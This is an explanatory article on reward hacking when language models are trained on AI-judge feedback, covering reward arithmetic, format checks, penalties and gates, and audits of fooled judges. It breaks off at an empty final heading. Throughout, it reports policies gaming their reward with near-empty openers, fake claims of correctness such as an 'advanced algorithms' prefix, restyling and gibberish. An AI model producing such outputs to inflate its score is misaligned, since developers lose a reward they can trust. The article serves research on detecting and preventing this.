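# Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback, and Format Checks as a Countermeasure

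## How AI feedback becomes a reward, and what it means to game it

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on rewards supplied by another AI model. In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a numerical reward, and learns to make the kinds of attempts that earn higher rewards. For a language model, each attempt is a written answer. A mathematics problem with a known solution is easy to grade, but many chatbot tasks, such as writing a summary or refusing a request tactfully, have no answer key. For these tasks, developers first paid people to compare answers, trained a scoring model on the comparisons, and used its scores as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLAIF follows the same procedure but uses an AI model to compare the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)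 describes this statistically as using the probability that an AI model prefers one answer to another in place of the probability that a human would.

From here on, "the policy" means the language model being trained, and "an AI judge" means a language model that reads an answer and returns a score or verdict used as the reward.

### Origins

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, using 16 short principles instead of human labels for harm. In the first stage, the model criticized and revised its own answers according to these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, which gave RLAIF its name, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to a provocative prompt. A separate model then answered a multiple-choice question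 about which was less harmful, based on one randomly drawn principle, and the probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. The researchers used about 183,000 of these AI comparisons, along with about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, to train a preference model that gives any answer a single score. They then used this score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant more harmless than ones trained on human feedback, but the researchers also found that too much training filled its replies with stock reassurance.

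That work did not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, did. On the task of summarizing Reddit posts, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to its starting point 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Because the human ratings played no part in training the AI-feedback policy, they show that AI feedback can produce real improvement, and the question is when it stops doing so.

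### One training step

Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt with one another.

Suppose the prompt is "My bicycle chain slips when I pedal hard. What should I check?" The policy writes four answers, which differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. (The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 answers per question.) An AI judge scores the four on a scale from 1 to 10 and returns 8, 6, 5 and 5. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, which is 6, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 1.22:

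advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The four advantages are roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. An answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below its group's average, and it determines whether training reinforces the answer. The update makes the wording of the first answer more probable and the wording of the last two less probable. The second answer's reward equals the average, so it has no effect in either direction. The cycle then repeats with other prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

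A judge may write a thoughtful paragraph before scoring a response 8, but in this scheme the paragraph affects the policy update only through that score.

Most recipes add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the model as it was before this training. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training maximizes the average reward minus this divergence times a coefficient, which was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls the penalty the main practical tool against optimizing a reward too far. However, the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether the move was an improvement.

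### Where the score comes from

The score in that example came from a judge reading the answer directly, which is one of three common arrangements. The oldest, used by Bai and colleagues, is a reward model trained on AI preferences. An AI model compares many pairs of answers in advance, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score one answer at a time. This is quick to run, but the reward model learned from answers written by an early version of the policy. As training changes the policy, its answers resemble those the reward model was trained on less and less, a problem Lee and colleagues describe as staleness.

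They proposed skipping the reward model and asking a general-purpose language model for a rating from 1 to 10 during training. Their reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 yields 7.5 before rescaling. Newer judges, called generative reward models, usually reason in writing before they score, and developers often train them for the job. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers at a time, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them.

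The third arrangement gives the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. For the bicycle question, a rubric might ask whether the answer names a likely cause, whether it gives a check the rider can carry out, and whether it mentions safety. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the basic reward as a weighted sum, multiplying the judge's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results. A rubric lets a person see why an answer scored well, but it also makes the reward depend heavily on whatever does the checking, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. An omission in the list does more damage in training than in ordinary grading because, as *RubricCraft* (2026) argues, once a rubric becomes a reward, the policy optimizes for its defects.

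By 2026 large developers were routinely using AI judges. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek kept simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For everything else, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced reward models that output only a score with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and its answering together. The company reports that this arrangement gives very robust scoring. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that, in general, judges and policies that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models rank possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train later versions. Shan and Shao's survey tabulates 19 rubric-based methods, covering text, software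 agents, images and audio. Running the judge has even become a hardware problem. One test setup in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) pairs a policy of 7 billion parameters with a judge of 30 billion. These examples cover only developers who publish their methods, but they are enough to establish that the practice is mainstream.

### Gaming the reward

All three arrangements produce a proxy score, a number that stands in for quality because nobody can measure quality itself at every step. Reward hacking, or gaming the reward, means raising the proxy score without improving real quality, or while making it worse. Wang and colleagues define it formally and more strictly, with one function for what the developers want and another for the proxy. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward answers that maximize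 the proxy function while degrading the function for what the developers want. The looser definition is more useful in practice because it also covers runs in which the score rises but the answers get no better.

Here is an invented reply to the bicycle question:

"Chain slip under load is an important safety concern and deserves a systematic approach. Start by considering the most likely causes and inspect each relevant component with care. Once you have identified the underlying issue, apply the appropriate remedy and test the bicycle in a safe area. If the problem persists, seek qualified help."

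With "chain slip" and "bicycle" replaced, the same text would serve for a lawnmower, since it names no part and no test. Yet a lenient judge using the rubric above could give it a 9 because it mentions causes, checks and safety. A blunt two-line reply telling the rider to measure the chain for wear, and to replace it if it has stretched, might get a 6 for leaving out the safety advice. If both are in the same group, the generic reply gets the larger advantage, and the next batch of answers will resemble it a little more. Selection on the score is enough to cause this, even if the policy has no intent to deceive.

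Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on held-out ones by the same measure that improved in training. A policy that games its reward can score better on held-out prompts too, because it has learned something general about the scorer. Setting aside prompts for testing therefore won't reveal reward hacking if the same judge grades them. Detecting it requires a measure of quality that plays no part in training, such as comparison with known answers or grading by a stronger judge.

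A judge can also be biased without being hackable. Suppose the judge in the earlier example adds two points to every score. The scores become 10, 8, 7 and 7, and the average rises from 6 to 8, but the advantages don't change because GRPO subtracts the average from each score. A bias does harm when it affects some answers in a group more than others, for instance if the judge adds two points only to answers that sound confident. Sounding confident then raises an answer's advantage, so training will make answers sound more confident whether or not they help the rider fix the chain.

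### Format checks and changing weights

One response to an unreliable AI judge is to add a format validator, which is ordinary code that checks the answer against a rule. It may be a parser, which tries to read the answer as structured data and fails if a bracket is missing. It may also be a schema check, which confirms that the required fields exist and hold the right type of content, or a file check, which looks for a file where the task required one. The policy cannot change the result with flattery or a confident tone, because the code tests only whether the answer meets the rule.

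Developers can connect a validator to the reward in several ways. For example, a repair shop's app might need the bicycle advice as a data record with two fields, "cause" and "check", and the judge might score the content from 0 to 1. One answer earns 0.8 for content but lacks its closing bracket.

- A format bonus adds something for a valid answer. With a bonus of 0.2, the broken answer gets 0.8 and a valid one with the same content gets 1.0.
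- A format penalty subtracts an amount when an answer breaks a format rule. With a penalty of 0.3, the broken answer falls to 0.5.
- A format gate sets the whole reward to zero, or to a fixed negative value, when an answer fails the check. The broken answer gets 0, whatever the judge thought of its content.

Some real training recipes combine bonuses of this kind with AI feedback. To train an agent that writes research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a weight of 0.5 to a rubric score from an AI judge, 0.2 each to format and citation quality, and 0.1 to the use of search.

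Those weights are fixed during training. A dynamic weight on one part of the reward changes as training proceeds. For example, the format term might have a weight of 0.5 for the first hundred steps, while many answers still fail to parse, and 0.1 once nearly all of them pass. Developers can also change what a term contains. After noticing replies like the lawnmower text, they might add a criterion halfway through the run that the answer must name a specific part. A changing reward may be harder to exploit, but Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and policy change in response to each other, they can form a feedback loop and the criteria can drift.

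A validator can establish only that a reply has the required format. The empty bicycle reply would pass the parser and the schema check as easily as good advice if the model split it across the two fields and closed the bracket. A model can also game a carelessly written rule. If the schema asks only for some text in each field, a single period is enough. How well format checks protect against reward hacking therefore depends on how much of the hacking breaks the format.

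Some of the evidence on that point comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program supplies the main score by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests on it. A fixed rule decides this reward, unlike AI feedback. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric scores from a judge as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". These experiments are still useful for studying gates, penalties and changing weights, since the arithmetic of the update is the same, but they should be labeled "program-checked" wherever they appear because they leave out the fallible judge.

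## What the reward formulas imply

How much a format check can limit reward hacking depends partly on the arithmetic of the reward formula, which developers can work out before training. This section starts with some broader results because they hold whether or not the reward includes a format term.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimize whatever path training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises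 that reward while leaving the owner worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

The robot has only eight combinations of rooms to choose from, but a language model's possible policies form a continuous space, because training can slightly raise or lower the probability of each word. For any set of policies with some volume in that space, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two such sums that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so some small change in the policy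 raises one and lowers the other. The result also applies when only policies that already score well are considered, because that set has volume too.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. According to a second theorem, the opposite holds for a finite list of policies, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.

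A judge's score with a format bonus added, or with a format gate in front of it, is still a single reward function, so the theorem covers it as well. A format check can change which exploits increase the reward, but it cannot prevent all of them unless the combined reward ranks policies the same way the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strict standard. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad path exists, even though training may never take it. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as when the proxy undervalues excellent behavior that training would be unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition meant to capture realistic cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the formal version, which first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy.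 Hacking then occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In RLAIF, the natural reference policy is the model before this training, so the test is whether fully optimizing the proxy would make the model's answers worse.

### Quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy is optimized against a reward model. Human raters were too expensive to use throughout training, so they replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

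They fitted the gold score with a short formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then for reinforcement learning

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest,

gold score = d × (α − βd).

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the reinforcement-learning peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same formula has the gold score back at its starting level once d is e times larger, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. (It fits poorly very close to the start.)

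Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

The set-up is limited because the gold model is not a person, the proxy stayed frozen during optimization, and the reinforcement learning used an older algorithm than GRPO. Later work broadly supports the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, doubling the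 useful divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the 2022 curve also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In that study, correcting for answer length, a well-known symptom of gaming, did not relieve the over-optimization and may have made it worse, which is a bad sign for any fix aimed at one visible symptom.

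Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy equals true quality plus such noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. For quality to fall, either the noise must have a different distribution or the errors must tend to occur with bad answers. The all-purpose bicycle reply shows errors occurring with bad answers, since the stock phrases that earn high scores from a lenient judge replace useful advice.

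### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and examines whether a KL penalty limits that error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the starting policy produces an answer overrated by more than t points with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and a shifted policy does so with probability 10/t. If t is 1,000, one answer in a hundred from the shifted policy is overrated by at least 1,000 points. This raises the average score by roughly 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If t is a million, the average rises at least as much and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. A policy can therefore get a huge proxy reward while staying almost identical to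 the original by this measure, even if its true quality is no better. If the starting probability were e^(−t) instead, a light tail, the same increase would require a KL divergence of about 10 however large t became.

These proofs show that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely produce other policies. Their reassuring theorem requires stronger conditions. If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. They suspect that real reward models violate the independence condition, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

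Tests of two open reward models suggested that both were light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, came from a project on AI feedback. A search for text with extremely high scores found inputs so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, and a judge that scores from 1 to 10 or a rubric that totals between 0 and 1 gives a bounded reward. These rewards can still be hacked in the ordinary way, when a modest error consistently favors wrong answers.

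### One group of four answers

A small example shows how a format term handles a modest error. A judge scores the content of four answers to one prompt from 0 to 1. A sound answer gets 0.6, and a gamed answer, like the all-purpose bicycle reply, gets 0.9. Another sound answer gets 0.7 but breaks the format, and a poor answer gets 0.3. For readability, the advantage here is the reward minus the group average. The example omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would rescale all four advantages by the same factor without changing their signs or order.

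| Answer | Judge score | Advantage with a format bonus of 0.5 | Advantage with a format gate | Advantage once all four are well formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Gamed | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.45 | +0.275 |
| Sound, bad format | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.45 | +0.075 |
| Poor | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.325 |

With the bonus, the rewards are 1.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.8, averaging 1.0. With the gate, they are 0.6, 0.9, 0 and 0.3, averaging 0.45. Both schemes push the malformed answer below even the poor one, so the policy will learn the format. Both also reinforce the gamed answer most, and more strongly than the judge's scores alone would, because the gamed answer is well formed and the malformed answer's failure keeps the average lower.

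The last column shows the case after the policy has learned the format. The bonus now adds 0.5 to every answer's reward and to the average, so it cancels, and every answer passes the gate. The format term therefore no longer affects the update, which depends only on the judge's scores, including its errors. The well-formed, sound answer that scored 0.6 even gets a slightly negative advantage, because the gamed answer has raised the average above that answer's reward.

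If all four answers fail the gate, every reward and their average are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group about format or content. Giving failed answers a fixed negative reward has the same result, because subtracting the average cancels it. If the format check instead adds a bonus and no answer earns it, the judge's scores remain in the rewards, so the policy still learns about content but not about format.

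Whether a model can start learning to pass a gate depends on how often a group contains at least one passing answer. If each answer passes with probability p, a group of G answers contains a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.5%, that is about 4% for a group of 8 and 27% for a group of 64. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a similar all-or-nothing reward, in which a program checked whether the model had produced an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterward. Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, which did not produce it in 10,000 samples, never learned it.

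One way around this is to grade failures by their severity. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains models to forecast past events without using facts from after a cutoff date. If any answer in a group contains a leaked fact, the rewards for the whole group depend only on leakage. Each answer receives e^(−0.5n) for n leaked claims, which is 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one leak and 0.37 for two. Accuracy affects the reward only when every answer in the group is clean. Across the paper's tasks, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. A format validator could count missing fields in the same way, although the model would still learn nothing from a group in which every answer is missing the same number.

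### How large a penalty has to be

The gamed answer above was well formed. Some exploits do disturb the format, and for those a large enough penalty can work. Suppose an exploit raises the judge's score by g over an honest answer's score s. The validator fails a share D of exploiting answers (its detection rate) and a share F of honest ones (its false-alarm rate), and each failure costs P. On average an exploiting answer earns s + g − PD and an honest one earns s − PF. Honesty pays better when

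P × (D − F) > g.

If the exploit gains 0.3, and the validator fails half of exploiting answers and a tenth of honest ones, then the penalty P must exceed 0.3 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75, which is severe for such a modest gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference between the two rates, D − F, matters more than the size of the penalty. If the exploit always parses and one honest answer in ten is missing a bracket, the difference is −0.1. A penalty of 0.75 then widens the exploit's lead from 0.3 to 0.375, and a larger penalty widens it further. Developers can estimate g by auditing the judge, and the two rates by running the validator on samples of exploits and honest answers.

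A gate acts like a penalty equal to the score the answer would have received. The average reward is (s + g)(1 − D) for the exploit and s(1 − F) for honest answers, so honest answers average more when s × (D − F) > g × (1 − D). With the same numbers, s must exceed 0.375. A gate that deters the exploit on easy prompts can therefore fail on hard ones, where honest answers score lower.

### Clipping and soft gates

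Many reward functions cut off negative totals at zero, which can quietly cancel a penalty. Clay and colleagues used such a function in a second experiment, in which a model practiced a single competition mathematics problem. A correct final answer earned 1.0. Otherwise a judge of 32 billion parameters checked five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The reward was then

max(0, score − 0.5 if the final answer is not in a box − 0.3 if the reasoning goes in circles).

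A parser reads the final answer from the box, so an unboxed attempt can earn at most the 0.6 available for the steps. An attempt that completes the first four steps earns 0.35. The format penalty of 0.5 lowers this to −0.15, and clipping raises it to 0, the same reward as for an attempt that completes no steps. The penalty therefore takes only 0.35 from the first attempt and nothing from the second. Once the reward is 0, the penalty for circular reasoning has no further effect.

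With the clip, the model's success rate on the problem still rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% with a reward for the correct answer alone. Clay and colleagues did not try the same reward without the clip, so it is unknown whether the clip lowered the success rate in that run.

Clipping can also make an exploit score higher on average than honesty, even when the penalty is large enough to prevent this without a clip. For example, an honest answer might be worth 0.2 and an exploit 0.5, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before and a penalty of 0.8, just above the required 0.75. Without a clip, honesty averages 0.12 and the exploit 0.10. With a clip at zero, honesty averages 0.18 and the exploit 0.25. The clip turns the penalty into a gate that gives every flagged answer a reward of zero, and at these rates an honest score of 0.2 is too low for the gate to favor honesty.

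A soft gate multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the violation grows but never drops below a positive floor. In the film-quotation experiment, an answer that contained the quotation lost reward in proportion to the extra text around it, down to a floor of 0.5. Beyond that point, more padding brought no further penalty, so padding that filled half of the permitted length earned the same reward as padding that filled 80% of it.

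In the four-answer group, a soft gate that halves the malformed answer's score gives it a reward of 0.35 and an advantage of −0.19. The policy still learns the format, but the malformed answer now ranks above the poor one, which better reflects its content. If all four answers are malformed, their rewards become 0.3, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15, so the group still provides a training signal, but that signal follows the judge's ranking, which puts the gamed answer first.

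### Adding, multiplying and normalizing

Multiplying a judge's score by 1 for a valid format and 0 for an invalid one is equivalent to a format gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) work out the wider relation between multiplying and gating in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer. When the task reward can only be 0 or 1, this is equivalent to a length penalty that applies only to correct answers, because a wrong answer gets 0 either way and a correct one gets 1 minus the penalty.

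The two designs differ when the reward is continuous, as an AI judge's usually is. A hard gate then needs a threshold for a good enough answer. Multiplying the reward by the length term needs no threshold and acts as a soft gate, because shortening an answer scored 0.1 gains far less than shortening one scored 0.9. Adding the length term instead would reward brevity equally regardless of the answer's quality, so the policy could make up for bad content with short answers.

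Li and colleagues tested this on chat, with a learned reward model as the scorer. Hard gates did worse than plain GRPO at every threshold tested and produced overly short answers. Multiplying the task reward by the length factor raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average length almost unchanged, at about 1,180 tokens. Plain GRPO reached 90.6 with answers twice as long. The benchmark's judge was not used in training, so these scores are better evidence than a rising reward. However, if every answer in a group has the same low task reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that reward, and the length factor regains its full effect.

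That division causes trouble for sums as well. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, which could be one for format and one for correctness. In one group, one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one of them, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, although an answer that gets everything right deserves a stronger push than one that gets half. (The figures use the sample standard deviation.)

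GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so the totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO does not recover every difference that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues also cite a case of three answers with, for example, format rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and correctness rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. The two normalized rewards for each answer are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel under GDPO too.

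Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a program to check its answers, and compared the methods over five runs each. GDPO produced the correct format 81% of the time and GRPO 76%. A version that subtracted the group average without dividing, as in the table above, ended at 0%. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. When answers tie on correctness, division magnifies the small difference in their format rewards, which may explain why the version without it failed. The table's simplified calculation is adequate for interpreting a single group, but using it for training is risky.

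*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of separate normalization. When the policy already scores almost perfectly on one term, the remaining variation in that term is mostly noise, and GDPO scales it up to the same size as real differences. If one answer in a group of 64 has a formatting slip, the format part of its advantage is about −7.9. *SAW* addresses this by adjusting the terms' weights during training.

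None of this corrects the judge's error. With equal weights, GDPO still gives the gamed answer in the four-answer group an advantage of +1.6, by far the largest. Liu and colleagues also recommend granting an easy reward only when a harder one passes a threshold. This raised accuracy in their mathematics runs, where a program checked the answers. If an AI judge supplied the harder reward, the gamed answer's 0.9 would pass almost any threshold.

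### Where the arithmetic stops

The penalty condition assumes a fixed detection rate, but the rate falls during training as exploits that fail the validator lose reward and become rarer, while those that pass it spread. A penalty that is large enough at the start of a run can therefore be too small by the end. Developers also cannot use the formulas to predict which exploits a policy will find, because advantages are computed only for answers the policy generates.

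A single update also affects answers outside its group. Clay and colleagues trained models on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, got better at mathematics, reproducing an earlier finding. OLMo 3, trained on 100 mathematics prompts, fell from 86% to about 32% on a standard test of school arithmetic problems. The arithmetic above does not explain either change, because random rewards favor no answer on average. Clay and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to what each already tended to write. They say that repeated training on a few prompts strengthened those tendencies, which were mostly correct only in Qwen.

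## Tests of AI judges before training

The reward formulas don't determine which bad answers a particular judge will accept, but developers can find out without training anything. They give a fixed judge answers that are wrong by construction and measure the share it accepts, which is its false-positive rate for that kind of answer. For example, a lone colon cannot be the solution to an algebra problem, so every acceptance is an error and nobody has to grade the answer. For judges that compare answers, developers can instead pair two answers with the same content but different styling. A judge unaffected by styling should choose each about half the time.

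### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a collapsed training run. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing openers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten such strings, including a blank space, a period and a colon, using five sets of reasoning questions. Each judge had the correct answer for comparison. Averaged over strings and question sets, Llama-3-70B accepted the strings 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%.

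Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge handles degenerate ones. Size is also a poor predictor, since within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters were harder to fool than those with 32 and 72 billion.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 471 mathematics problems using 13 patterns of fake answers, from a lone "{" to a bare claim that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the worst result, accepting 77.9% of answers that contained a claim of correctness and a vague reference to a proof. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only about 1% of the fake answers in this test.

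The prompts probably explain much of that difference. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their prompts to general-purpose judges and told the judges to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues had found that leaving out the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. The two studies also used different strings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Still, a judge's false-positive rate evidently depends on its prompt, so an audit should use the same prompt as training.

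### Restyled answers

A program can easily catch a lone colon, but styling is harder to police because it is often legitimate. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a feature such as bold text from chatbot answers and asked judges to choose between the original and the edited version, using 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, and the version with a list 75.75% of the time.

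They also measured how little biased data gives a reward model such a preference. They removed every example containing the feature from a set of preference comparisons, then added back a few in which the formatted answer always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. A chat model trained on the reward models' choices used more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model had received no biased examples.

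Newer judges have similar preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o, the fifth judge, was close to the human average. Both the markdown and plain prose versions would pass a format validator.

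### What a judge accepts and what a policy finds

These tests examine the judge alone, and a policy may never produce the strings that fool it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to grade mathematics more accurately, then used it as a backup to a rule-based checker to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o independently graded samples during training. After about 450 steps the training reward jumped, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy was answering with single characters such as "{" or with long gibberish. The policy did not exploit the original judge, although in the audit that judge had accepted 23.6% of empty-symbol answers, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws.

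*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separated the two factors by planting errors in an otherwise perfect program that checked answers to arithmetic problems during training. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. Another accepted only those on one side, and training ended worse even though this checker made fewer errors at the start. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its sound arithmetic, but its progress stalled. When it was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with invented results, and its accuracy collapsed. The outcome depended mainly on how often the policy already wrote in the rewarded way and whether that way of writing tended to go with correct answers.

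### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a number that developers can calculate before training. A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They call the expected number of rewarded examples per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × rate at which the policy produces the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

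In one run, the policy first exploited a pattern called an adversarial prefix ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."), although the judge was easier to fool with a bare assertion of correctness. The policy wrote 256 answers per step, and 2.13% of them, or about 5.5, contained the prefix. The judge accepted the prefix on 61% of problems, so the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. The judge accepted bare assertions 90% of the time, but the policy wrote them in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4.

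The experiment covered 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and the reasoning openers from Zhao and colleagues. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of them, so Lyu and colleagues seeded the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the strings, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every dose, regardless of its false-positive rate. Before training began, they sampled 4,000 answers from each policy on each set of problems and recorded its exposure to each pattern, meaning how often it produced that pattern.

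One study ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with seven judges and no KL penalty. A hidden program containing the right answers provided an independent measure of correctness. The study counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that used it and still passed the judge had risen, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

### Which pattern came first

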